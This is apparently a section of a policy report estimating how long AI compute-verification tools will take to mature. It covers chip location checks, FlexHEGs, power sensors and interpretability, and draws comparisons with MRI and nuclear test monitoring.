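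Signal timing can check a chip's location without a visit. Servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds puts the chip within roughly 100*t* kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive early. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports chip tracking, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. The weak point is the private key, a secret number the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device at the approved site and take the real chip elsewhere.

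A verifier can check that the deployed model is the one that was tested by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that runs only approved code and that even the chip's owner can't look into. The environment computes a hash of the model, a short string that changes if anyone alters the weights. If the hashes from testing and deployment match, the model is the same, and the verifier never has to see the weights. Anthropic's inference-verification prototype has a similar goal within one company. Some Nvidia chips already have trusted execution environments, but it is unclear whether these would withstand an attack by a state.

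Several mechanisms could show what the chips are running. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips or out of the building. Power sensors could distinguish training a model from generating text with it, because the two draw electricity in different patterns. States could also arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could handle text generation but not the heavy traffic of a large training run.

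The most thorough option is to re-run part of the declared work. The developer keeps a detailed log, and the verifier repeats randomly chosen segments in a data centre that both sides trust. If a fraction *f* of the segments are false and the verifier repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 10% of segments false and 30 repeated, the chance is 96%. This holds only if repeating a false segment always exposes it, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such re-runs as an unsolved problem.

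A verifier would then add up all the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done. The two figures may not match even if the developer is honest. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer who reports a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory. The declaration would then omit a third of the chips' work, and a developer hiding a training run could give the same explanation for the gap.

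### FlexHEGs

A FlexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would combine several of these functions in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would sign claims about the AI chip's work and could also enforce rules on it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Devices could exchange authenticated messages, so thousands of them could jointly support a claim about one large training run.

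With this design, states could change the rules later through updates, so they wouldn't have to settle every policy before the hardware went into production. Inspectors could also fit some versions to existing chips. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than a leading AI chip, which makes it easier to manufacture and secure. However, each state would still have to make sure the other had not built a backdoor into the processor or the enclosure.

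### Estimates by mechanism

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and implement each mechanism. Their appendix covers dozens, including these:

| Mechanism | Time needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | High |
| Inspectors who count chips; cameras in data centres | Under 1 year | High |
| Whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year | High |
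| Comparing power use and network traffic with recordings of approved work | Under 2 years | High |
| Slow links between groups of chips | 1–2 years | High |
| Location checks by signal timing | 2–4 years | High |
| Trusted execution environments | 1–4 years | Medium |
| Re-running part of the declared work | 1–5 years | Medium |
| A data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years | Medium |
| Main FlexHEG design | 2–5 years | Medium |
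| Blocking the operations that training requires | 2–15 years | Low |

For all their estimates, Scher and Thiergart assume that governments around the world respond to AI risk with the kind of political will the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. "High" feasibility means that they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. They describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

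Although location checks are rated highly feasible, they still take two to four years. The timing method is straightforward, but a version that could withstand attacks by a state may need new chips with better-protected keys, followed by extensive testing. Some of this work must be done in sequence, because the chips have to be built before they can be tested.

The mechanisms that take under a year mostly depend on access. Scher and Thiergart stress that states can often substitute access for technology, for instance by letting inspectors into a data centre instead of waiting for chips that report their own location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further by requiring owners to switch off their chips where verification methods can't give enough assurance, with inspectors checking that they stay off.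 An agreement therefore wouldn't have to wait for FlexHEGs, but its members would lose a great deal of useful computing until FlexHEGs or something similar arrived.

The figures for FlexHEGs are not entirely consistent. The report's summary says one version could be designed and tested in under two years, while the appendix gives two to five years for the main design. A passage on location checks allows one to two years for development and another for mass production and installation. The shorter figures seem to be for a narrower device, and they don't include installation. MIRI, where Scher and Thiergart wrote the report, published a *Summary* in 2026 that gives no revised estimates.

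### What Oxford and RAND concluded

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar overall answer in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report. They think states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". In their summary table, they rate such rules as unverifiable today but expect them to be verifiable after five years of serious work. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

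They are much more hopeful about devices outside the chip than about new features inside it. Outside devices can use older manufacturing methods, and rival states could make them together, so designing, building and deploying them might take as little as several months. A leading AI chip is too complex for anyone to check its whole structure without destroying it. Even after designers finished a new feature, chips with it would take several years to become a meaningful share of the total.

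The Oxford estimate of "several months" is far shorter than the two to five years for a FlexHEG, partly because it is for a device with one narrow purpose rather than a flexible one. It also looks optimistic for a whole system. Harack and colleagues say that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time involved in their own scheme for recording network traffic, which also needs a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected.

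Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own, and describe the obstacles. They give no dates in their summary.

| Layer | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design; adoption by the leading chip designers |
| Network taps | A method for showing from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work; small clusters that both sides trust |
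| Power meters and other sensors | Tests for data and code that could fool a re-run; good predictions of how much power honest work should use; tamper-proof server enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | How many people know about a violation, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether those people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | How much it would find, and whether other countries could check it |

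Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified. However, they expect that states could circumvent the first three layers of verification until research progresses substantially. The last three layers need little new technology. Several layers could still fail together, because a small, loyal team at an undeclared site would avoid the taps and sensors and leave few people for inspectors to interview.

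The three reports also share authors. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND reports. All three conclude that states could verify rules on large-scale AI once more research is done, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reports were independent.

### How long new chips take to spread

If a mechanism works only on new chips, it has to wait for them to replace or outnumber the old ones. Suppose there are *N* chips today and the total grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years there are *Ngᵗ* chips. If none have retired, *N* of them are old, so the share with the new feature is

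1 − *N*/(*Ngᵗ*) = 1 − 1/*gᵗ*

Two published estimates of the number of high-performance AI chips in the world give a rough value for *g*. Scher and Thiergart put the number in the low millions in November 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million from the research group Epoch AI. If "low millions" means two to five million, the total grew four- to tenfold in the 20 months between the two papers, or by a factor of about 2.3 to 4 a year. The two estimates may not cover the same chips.

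| Yearly growth factor | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 42% | 12.6 years |
| 2.3 | 57% | 81% | 92% | 2.8 years |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 98% | 1.7 years |

At recent growth rates, reaching 90% coverage would take about four to five years, including two years for design and testing. Newer chips are also faster, so their share of total computing power would rise sooner than their share of all chips.

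Several proposed agreements would cap chip production. A cap that held growth to 20% a year would lengthen the wait for 90% coverage to more than twelve years, as the first row shows. Such an agreement would need devices that inspectors can add to existing chips.

A high share can also be misleading because the old chips still exist. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and 20 million old chips would be enough for about 4,000 such groups. If the total grows 2.3-fold in a year, starting a year later would leave 46 million chips without the feature. Fitting devices to the present 20 million within a year would require handling about 55,000 chips a day, though one enclosure could hold several chips. Scher and Thiergart allowed a year to produce and fit the devices when the total was several times smaller.

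### Location checks in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised location (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect some sites after delivery. 100,000 chips is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide total.

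Technology doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the law, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

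The Chip Security Act is now close to passing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill. A March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the government a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Periodic inspections would count as such a mechanism, so the law may not make signal timing universal.

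The accuracy of early forecasts about chip location checks depends on whom the checks have to stop. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, judged that software-only checks were feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It was right about feasibility, but its cost estimate looks too low for a full system. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" for signal timing backed by inspections. CSET thinks such a system would generate leads and impose costs on smugglers, but that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. It recommends a testing period before the government mandates any one method.

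Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years was for a check that a state could not defeat, and their range began in November 2026. It is unclear whether Nvidia's software meets that standard, because nobody has publicly shown that the chips' keys would survive a physical attack by a state. For catching smugglers, location checks have reached the second rung of the maturity ladder, since they run on large numbers of chips in real use, though nobody has published a detection rate. They are less mature for verifying a treaty.

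### Power sensors on the test bench

Researchers have made progress with power sensors, but only on a small scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier tests from the same year in which software learned to recognise training from labelled examples. In both tests, the software was 97–98% accurate on ordinary work. When operators disguised the training in ways the software hadn't seen, detection fell as low as 43% in the first test and 48% in the second, though an additional check in the second test brought it back to at least 98%.

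Kimpson's software instead learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. On the test day, the system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If the episodes were independent, 188 successes would put the miss rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. But the episodes all involved one chip, one small model and one way of hiding the training, and Kimpson did not test the system against an operator who adapts to it.

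The system also depends on clean recordings of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of one set of these recordings would exceed it. If training makes up slightly more than 5% of that set, the threshold rises to the level of training. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to 340 clean ones reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, so an operator would need to run only about 90 seconds of training while the verifier was recording. A simple test would not have revealed the problem, because the faulty system raised no alarms on permitted work and still flagged undisguised training more than 99% of the time.

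One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to measure the rate well, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together, which a large training run would probably cause. Nobody has yet shown how well this works in a data centre.

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that used sensors outside the chip in this way. Scher and Thiergart had estimated that the approach would take under two years, but exactly two years later it had reached only the first rung of the ladder. This doesn't prove their estimate wrong, because the political will they assumed never appeared, but it shows that such an estimate is a poor guide to the date when a tool will be ready.

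### Taps, FlexHEGs and hidden chips

Network taps for this purpose are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device at the link between a data centre and the outside world. One device could cover a whole cluster, so each server would not need its own tap. The device would supply raw evidence of what passed through the link, but verifiers would still need a way to work out whether the activity was allowed.

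*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the options for a FlexHEG's processor, its enclosure and the modifications to the AI chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. It is unclear whether anyone has since built a complete device, let alone had a hostile team try to break into one. Some of the same technology must also be ready before companies can be audited at AAL-4.

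None of these devices can monitor a chip that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific buildings. It could trace 15.7 million to a company, but hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence agencies and access to sales records should do better.

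Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden chips to become unworkable before monitoring known ones does, as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. If states first track every new chip from the factory, they only have to find the hidden ones once, when the agreement begins. That search gets harder with every year that chips go untracked.

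## Estimating the wait from how long technologies usually take

Most of the forecasts so far came from people who looked at one tool and judged how much work remained. Another approach is to ignore the details of the tool and ask how long similar projects took. New technologies have typically taken decades to get from invention to wide use, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of a few years. But it's unclear which past projects are similar enough to count. In the example below, estimates of the chance of a mature interpretability tool within five years range from 5% to 83%, depending on which reasonable choice is made.

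### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to make plans that are unrealistically close to the best case, even when the planner knows that similar projects usually ran late. Kahneman's favourite example was a team he worked with in the 1970s on a curriculum about decision-making for Israeli schools. The members estimated that they needed roughly another two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how other teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

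In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy became known as reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, looks at how their results were distributed, and moves away from the typical result only as far as there is good evidence that this project is different. Unlike AI researchers' survey forecasts, past durations don't depend on how anyone phrases a question. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the method into a practical procedure. Under guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004, railway planners should add 40% to their cost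 estimate if they can accept an even chance of overspending, or 57% to reduce that chance to one in five.

A reference class can also consist of projects that started at the same stage of maturity. In 2008 Gregory Dubos, Joseph Saleh and Robert Braun examined 28 NASA programmes and found that schedules tended to slip more when the technology had a lower technology readiness level (TRL) at the start. This is a reason to add a bigger margin to estimates for FlexHEGs, which are still mostly designs, than for location checks, which already run on many chips. But a margin can only be added to an existing schedule, and nobody has one for validating interpretability.

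### From invention to wide use

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (2018), Gross, Hanna and colleagues timed 13 technologies, including consumer products such as the mobile phone, from the first laboratory test until use first reached 20% of its peak. They measured use by the number of units in use or, for electricity, by installed capacity. If use was still growing, they took 20% of the latest figure instead.

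| Group | Median years from invention to market | Median years from market to wide use | Median total | Range of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products that replaced an existing one | 10 | 15 | 27 | 20–32 |
| Products for new markets | 21 | 16.5 | 35.5 | 22–69 |
| Ways of generating electricity | 24 | 19 | 43 | 39–55 |
| All 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 | 20–69 |

Of the 13 technologies, the flat LCD television was the fastest and the car was the slowest. People who haven't seen such figures tend to guess much shorter times. University College Cork's *How long does energy innovation take* describes energy engineering students there who guessed that their new technology would need eight to ten years to reach 20% of its market. None of the 13 technologies reached that share in under 20 years.

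The totals depend on some debatable choices. For solar panels, the count starts with a silicon cell that Bell Laboratories built in 1954, although scientists had established the underlying effect in the 1870s. The 24-year figure for LED lights is a minimum, because they had not reached the threshold in Britain when the data ended in 2016. If they take much longer, the median for all 13 technologies could rise from 32 years to as much as 39.

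Some of the delays also had little to do with technology. A European restriction on burning gas for electricity lasted from 1975 to 1990. Once it ended, efficient gas turbines spread through Britain in five years.

The most useful pattern for AI safety is that products tended to spread faster when they could use existing infrastructure and institutions. Gross and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, but the pattern makes sense. A company's own staff can add a tool like Petri to their release checks, so it can become routine quickly. Surprise inspections at AAL-4 and treaty devices inside data centres need new institutions as well as new technology, so the slower products are a better guide to how long they will take.

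### Seventeen years from research to practice

People who write about medical research often say that it takes 17 years to reach patients. The figure comes from Balas and Boren's 2000 review, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. For nine procedures, such as mammograms and flu vaccination, they divided the share of eligible patients receiving each one by the years since a landmark trial. The average increase was 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure would go from no use to 50% use in 15.6 years. This includes at least 6.3 years for the evidence to reach reviews and textbooks, leaving 9.3 years for doctors to act on it. Writing up a study and getting it accepted brings the total to about 17 years.

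The wait varies widely between procedures. Applying the same method to each one separately gives about 8 years for cholesterol screening and 45 for drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. The 15.6-year figure comes from averaging the nine rates and converting the result to a wait, whereas averaging the nine waits directly gives about 20 years. The method also assumes that use grows by the same amount every year, but new practices more often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

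*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Two other sources also gave 17 years, but one had traced citations back through four generations of papers on newborn care, and the other gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. The original total was also uncertain, because one of its components ranged from 6 to 13 years, so the sum could be anything from 17 to 23.

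A short delay isn't always good. Morris and colleagues mention that for 25 years doctors widely gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution, without evidence that it worked. Adopting AI auditing tools before anyone has measured their error rates carries a similar risk.

Medicine can also move much faster. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* considers how a wait of 17 years might shrink to 17 months. British regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, within eleven months of the virus's genetic sequence being published. The vaccine built on decades of earlier research, and governments paid for companies to run steps in parallel that they would normally take one at a time.

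Validation was quick because so many people were catching COVID-19. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within months, 162 of them in the placebo group, which was enough to measure how well the vaccine worked. Money alone could not have produced those cases, just as it can't give AI auditors naturally occurring flaws to find.

### Magnetic resonance imaging

Amodei hopes for a tool he calls an "MRI for AI", so the history of magnetic resonance imaging is a natural comparison. MRI scanners work because hydrogen nuclei behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, the nuclei respond to radio waves at a frequency proportional to the field's strength. Teams led by Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell detected this effect in ordinary matter in 1946, and chemists then used it to analyse samples.

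In 1971 Raymond Damadian reported that tumours and healthy tissue from rats gave different magnetic resonance signals. Paul Lauterbur then found a way to make pictures from such signals. He made the magnetic field slightly stronger on one side, so that nuclei in different places responded at different frequencies, which showed where each signal came from. His first published image, in 1973, showed two small tubes of water. Damadian's team produced a crude image of a human chest in 1977 after almost five hours of scanning, and a team in Aberdeen made the first clinically useful scan of a patient in 1980. US regulators approved commercial MRI scanners in 1984. By 2002 there were about 22,000 scanners worldwide, and doctors were ordering some 60 million scans a year.

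Approval therefore came 38 years after the physics but only 11 years after the first image. If sparse autoencoders in October 2023 were interpretability's equivalent of the first image, the same 11-year wait would end in 2034, within Amodei's range. If the equivalent was instead the study of single neurons that began in 2014, the 11 years have already passed.

Measured error rates for particular decisions came much later. A British trial called PROMIS, published in 2017, tested whether MRI could show which men with suspected prostate cancer needed a biopsy. In the trial, 576 men had a scan, a standard biopsy and a very thorough biopsy that served as the correct answer. MRI detected 93% of the significant cancers, compared with 48% for the standard biopsy, but MRI correctly cleared only 41% of the men without significant cancer. By this report's definition, MRI became mature for that decision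 33 years after regulators approved the machine. The trial was only possible because surgeons could remove tissue and examine it, a kind of ground truth that interpretability lacks.

Functional MRI may be an even closer match, because it is used to infer what a brain is doing rather than what it looks like. It detects changes in blood oxygen, and researchers began using it on people in the early 1990s. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested its standard statistical methods on scans of 499 resting people, which should have contained no real effect. Some methods meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them up to 70% of the time. Thousands of scientists had used functional MRI for about 25 years before anyone ran this check on such a scale.

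### A worked estimate

We can also make a rough estimate without choosing a particular technology for comparison. Suppose the goal is an interpretability tool that finds hidden flaws in frontier models at a known and acceptably low error rate. Counting from 2014, researchers will have pursued it without success for *T* = 12 years by the end of 2026. We want to estimate the chance that they succeed in the next *n* = 5 years. These numbers are only illustrative.

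The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any work begins, all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *T* years of failure, the probability that the next year also fails is then (*T* + 1)/(*T* + 2). For *n* more years of failure, the probabilities multiply and most of the terms cancel:

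(*T* + 1)/(*T* + 2) × (*T* + 2)/(*T* + 3) × … × (*T* + *n*)/(*T* + *n* + 1) = (*T* + 1)/(*T* + *n* + 1)

This gives a 13/18 chance of failure, or a 28% chance of success. But the answer changes if the calculation uses months or decades instead of years. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. The chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33% if a decade counts as one trial, but 48% if each year does.

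They remove the problem by dividing time into ever smaller pieces. With *k* pieces per year, the chance of failure is (*kT* + 1)/(*k*(*T* + *n*) + 1), which approaches *T*/(*T* + *n*) as *k* grows. The chance of success is therefore

*n*/(*T* + *n*) = 5/17 ≈ 29%

The formula always gives an even chance that the remaining wait is no longer than the wait so far. A team that had worked for one month would therefore have an even chance of finishing by the end of the second, which is implausible for a new project. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too optimistic when little time has passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

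Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, corrects for this in a forecast of artificial general intelligence. He points out that Laplace's rule, applied year by year, would have given researchers a 91% chance of building it within their first ten years. He replaces the rule's starting assumption with one that draws on reference classes. If *M* is the median wait that seemed reasonable before the work began, the simplest version of his method gives a chance of success of *n*/(*M* + *T* + *n*). For the interpretability example, this produces:

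| Median wait expected at the start | Where the figure comes from | Chance of success by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | No prior idea of the timescale | 29% |
| 18 years | Invention to market, 13 technologies | 14% |
| 32 years | Invention to wide use, 13 technologies | 10% |
| 75 years | 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved | 5% |

The last row uses Davidson's list of scientific and technological successes. He considers his reference-class arguments fairly weak and says people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

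### Counting effort instead of years

All these figures treat 2014 and 2026 as equally likely to produce success, although far more people now work on interpretability. Suppose instead that each unit of work has the same chance of success, and that the amount of work done per year has doubled every two years since 2014 and will keep doing so. The total work done after *t* years is then proportional to 2^(*t*/2) − 1. That comes to 63 units by the end of 2026 and 361 by the end of 2031. Using work in place of time in the simple formula gives

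(361 − 63)/361 ≈ 83%

The chance is much higher because the next five years would bring almost five times as much work as the previous twelve. If effort doubled only every four years, the chance would be 61%.

This version assumes that a year of one person's work contributes as much in a crowded field as in a nearly empty one. Davidson prefers to assume that each 1% increase in the total work done so far has the same chance of success, which means later discoveries take more work than earlier ones. When effort grows at a steady exponential rate, the number of 1% increases is about the same every year. The estimate then depends on how many years pass, as it did before, and returns to roughly 29%.

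So two people who agree on how fast the field is growing could still put the chance at 29% or 83%, depending on how much they think extra researchers help. Davidson found a similar spread for artificial general intelligence. Under Laplace's starting assumption, changing only what counted as a trial moved his estimated chance of success by 2036 from 14% to 71%.

Progress on AI safety tools can be measured in effort where many teams can share the work, but calendar time is a better measure for steps that must happen in sequence. A tool needs both kinds of work before it is mature, so 83% looks too high even if the assumed growth in effort is right.

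The formulas also don't account for how close researchers are to the goal. Companies already use interpretability in release audits, but the formulas would give the same estimate if it still worked only on tiny models. A serious forecast would need to adjust for this progress, and the adjustment could easily matter more than the choice of formula.

### How well the comparison fits

Failed technologies are missing from most of this evidence. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had succeeded, partly because good data were available for them. If comparable inventions failed at the 40% rate Fox recalled for curriculum teams, the 13 successes would represent about 22 attempts. It would then have taken about 46 years for half of the attempts to reach wide use, compared with a median of 32 years for the successes alone. If more than half of all attempts failed, there would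 be no median wait. A list of failed methods for checking complex systems would be very useful, but failed projects leave fewer records.

The energy figures are probably too long for software. Sparse autoencoders went from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet in seven months, while the quickest of the 13 technologies took five years to get from invention to market. Factories, power stations and household budgets then slowed the spread of physical products, but a company can copy a working audit tool almost for free. The median of another 18 years that the technologies took to spread after reaching the market is therefore a poor guide to interpretability. It is more relevant to devices that inspectors must build and install, although fast growth in the number of AI chips could shorten the wait for features built into new chips.

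Software still needs validation, and the medical cases may be a better guide to how that happens than the energy ones. They suggest that people start using a tool long before they know its error rate, and that measuring the error rate takes a separate effort that may come decades later.

Evidence about medical tools stays useful for a long time because human bodies change very slowly. The 2017 PROMIS results are still informative about prostates today, but a study of 2017's AI models would be little help in judging current ones. Flu vaccines are a better comparison because the virus keeps changing. Manufacturers update the vaccine each season, and regulators generally allow this without a new large trial because the production method is already familiar. As a result, nobody can measure how well a new version works until people are already relying on it. The US Centers for Disease Control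 and Prevention estimates that effectiveness has ranged from about 10% in one season to 60% in another.

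## How long earlier inspection regimes took

The technologies in the last section mostly had willing buyers, but an inspection tool also needs the consent of the people being inspected. Getting that consent has usually taken longer than developing the technique. Most of the techniques described here worked within about a decade of the first serious need for them, while agreement to use them took from two years to more than half a century.

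In the table, technical time is the period from the first need to a technique that could meet it. Institutional time is how long governments or companies then took to make that technique a trusted routine.

| What inspectors had to check | First need | Technical time | Institutional time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an underground shock was a nuclear test | 1958 | About 10 years | About 30 years to the first certified stations of a global network; the treaty is still not in force |
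| Whether a factory was shipping banned missiles | 1986 | 3 months for a test gate, about 4 years for an X-ray machine | About 2 years, but nearly 30 since the West first asked for inspectors on Soviet soil |
| Whether an object was a real warhead | 1960s | Over 30 years to working prototypes | No treaty has used one |
| Whether a US company's accounts were honest | 19th century | Short, though auditors added some basic checks only in 1939 | Decades to a legal requirement, then almost 70 years to a regulator for auditors |
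| Whether countries supervised their airlines properly | 1944 | Almost none | About 55 years |

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

In September 1957 the United States carried out the first nuclear test that trapped all its radioactive debris underground. Tests in the air or the sea release debris and sound waves. From a distance, the only sign of a deep underground test is ground shaking, which earthquakes also cause.

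Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a complete nuclear test ban. They had data from only one underground explosion. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how they settled on a network of 160 to 170 land stations. The experts expected the network to identify 90% of earthquakes equal in strength to a 5-kiloton explosion, which is about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

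Their method used P-waves, the fastest seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. But background noise often hid the first movement. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that, according to new test data, the network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look just like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

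Another problem in 1959 was deliberate evasion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity, a trick known as decoupling, could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. An official panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. The panel also recommended a large research programme, which became Project Vela. Federal support for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year, and the panel's plan raised it to about $18 million. Part of the money paid for about 125 standard seismic stations around the world.

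The method that finally worked compared P-waves with the slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface. A 1963 study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions found that, for signals of similar size, most earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than explosions did. By the late 1960s seismologists had the capability that the United States had wanted in 1963. They could rule out about 90% of events above magnitude 4.5 as too deep or too far out at sea to be tests, and could identify the rest from their surface waves.

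The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because officials thought nobody could monitor tests there. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. These gave seismologists a steady supply of real explosions to study, so the failure to ban underground tests helped produce the tool for detecting them. Interpretability researchers still lack a comparable supply of real cases to study.

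Even so, results from one test site could mislead at another. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from its magnitude *m*. Richards and Zavales give these later formulas for typical explosions:

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Main Soviet site: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. A Soviet test at that limit would have a magnitude of about 6.08, which the formula for Nevada tests would convert to about 470 kilotons. American analysts knew they needed a correction but disagreed about its size. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating stalled the treaty in the Senate. An auditor who measures a tool's error rate on planted flaws and applies it to natural ones could make the same kind of mistake.

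In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The scientists buried a cable near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. The two sides then agreed on further verification measures, and the United States ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in December 1990, 16 years after signing it (The Moscow Times, 2018).

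Governments agreed the text of a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996, more than 25 years after seismologists could have monitored the limit under discussion in the early 1960s. By then, missing technology can't have been the main obstacle. The treaty organisation certified its first monitoring facilities in 2000 and had certified 300 of the planned 337 by 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. It has certified only a handful more since, because the last sites are the hardest logistically and politically. The treaty is still not in force because nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have yet to ratify it, according to the organisation's fact sheet (CTBTO, 2026). Until they do, nobody has the right to demand an on-site inspection.

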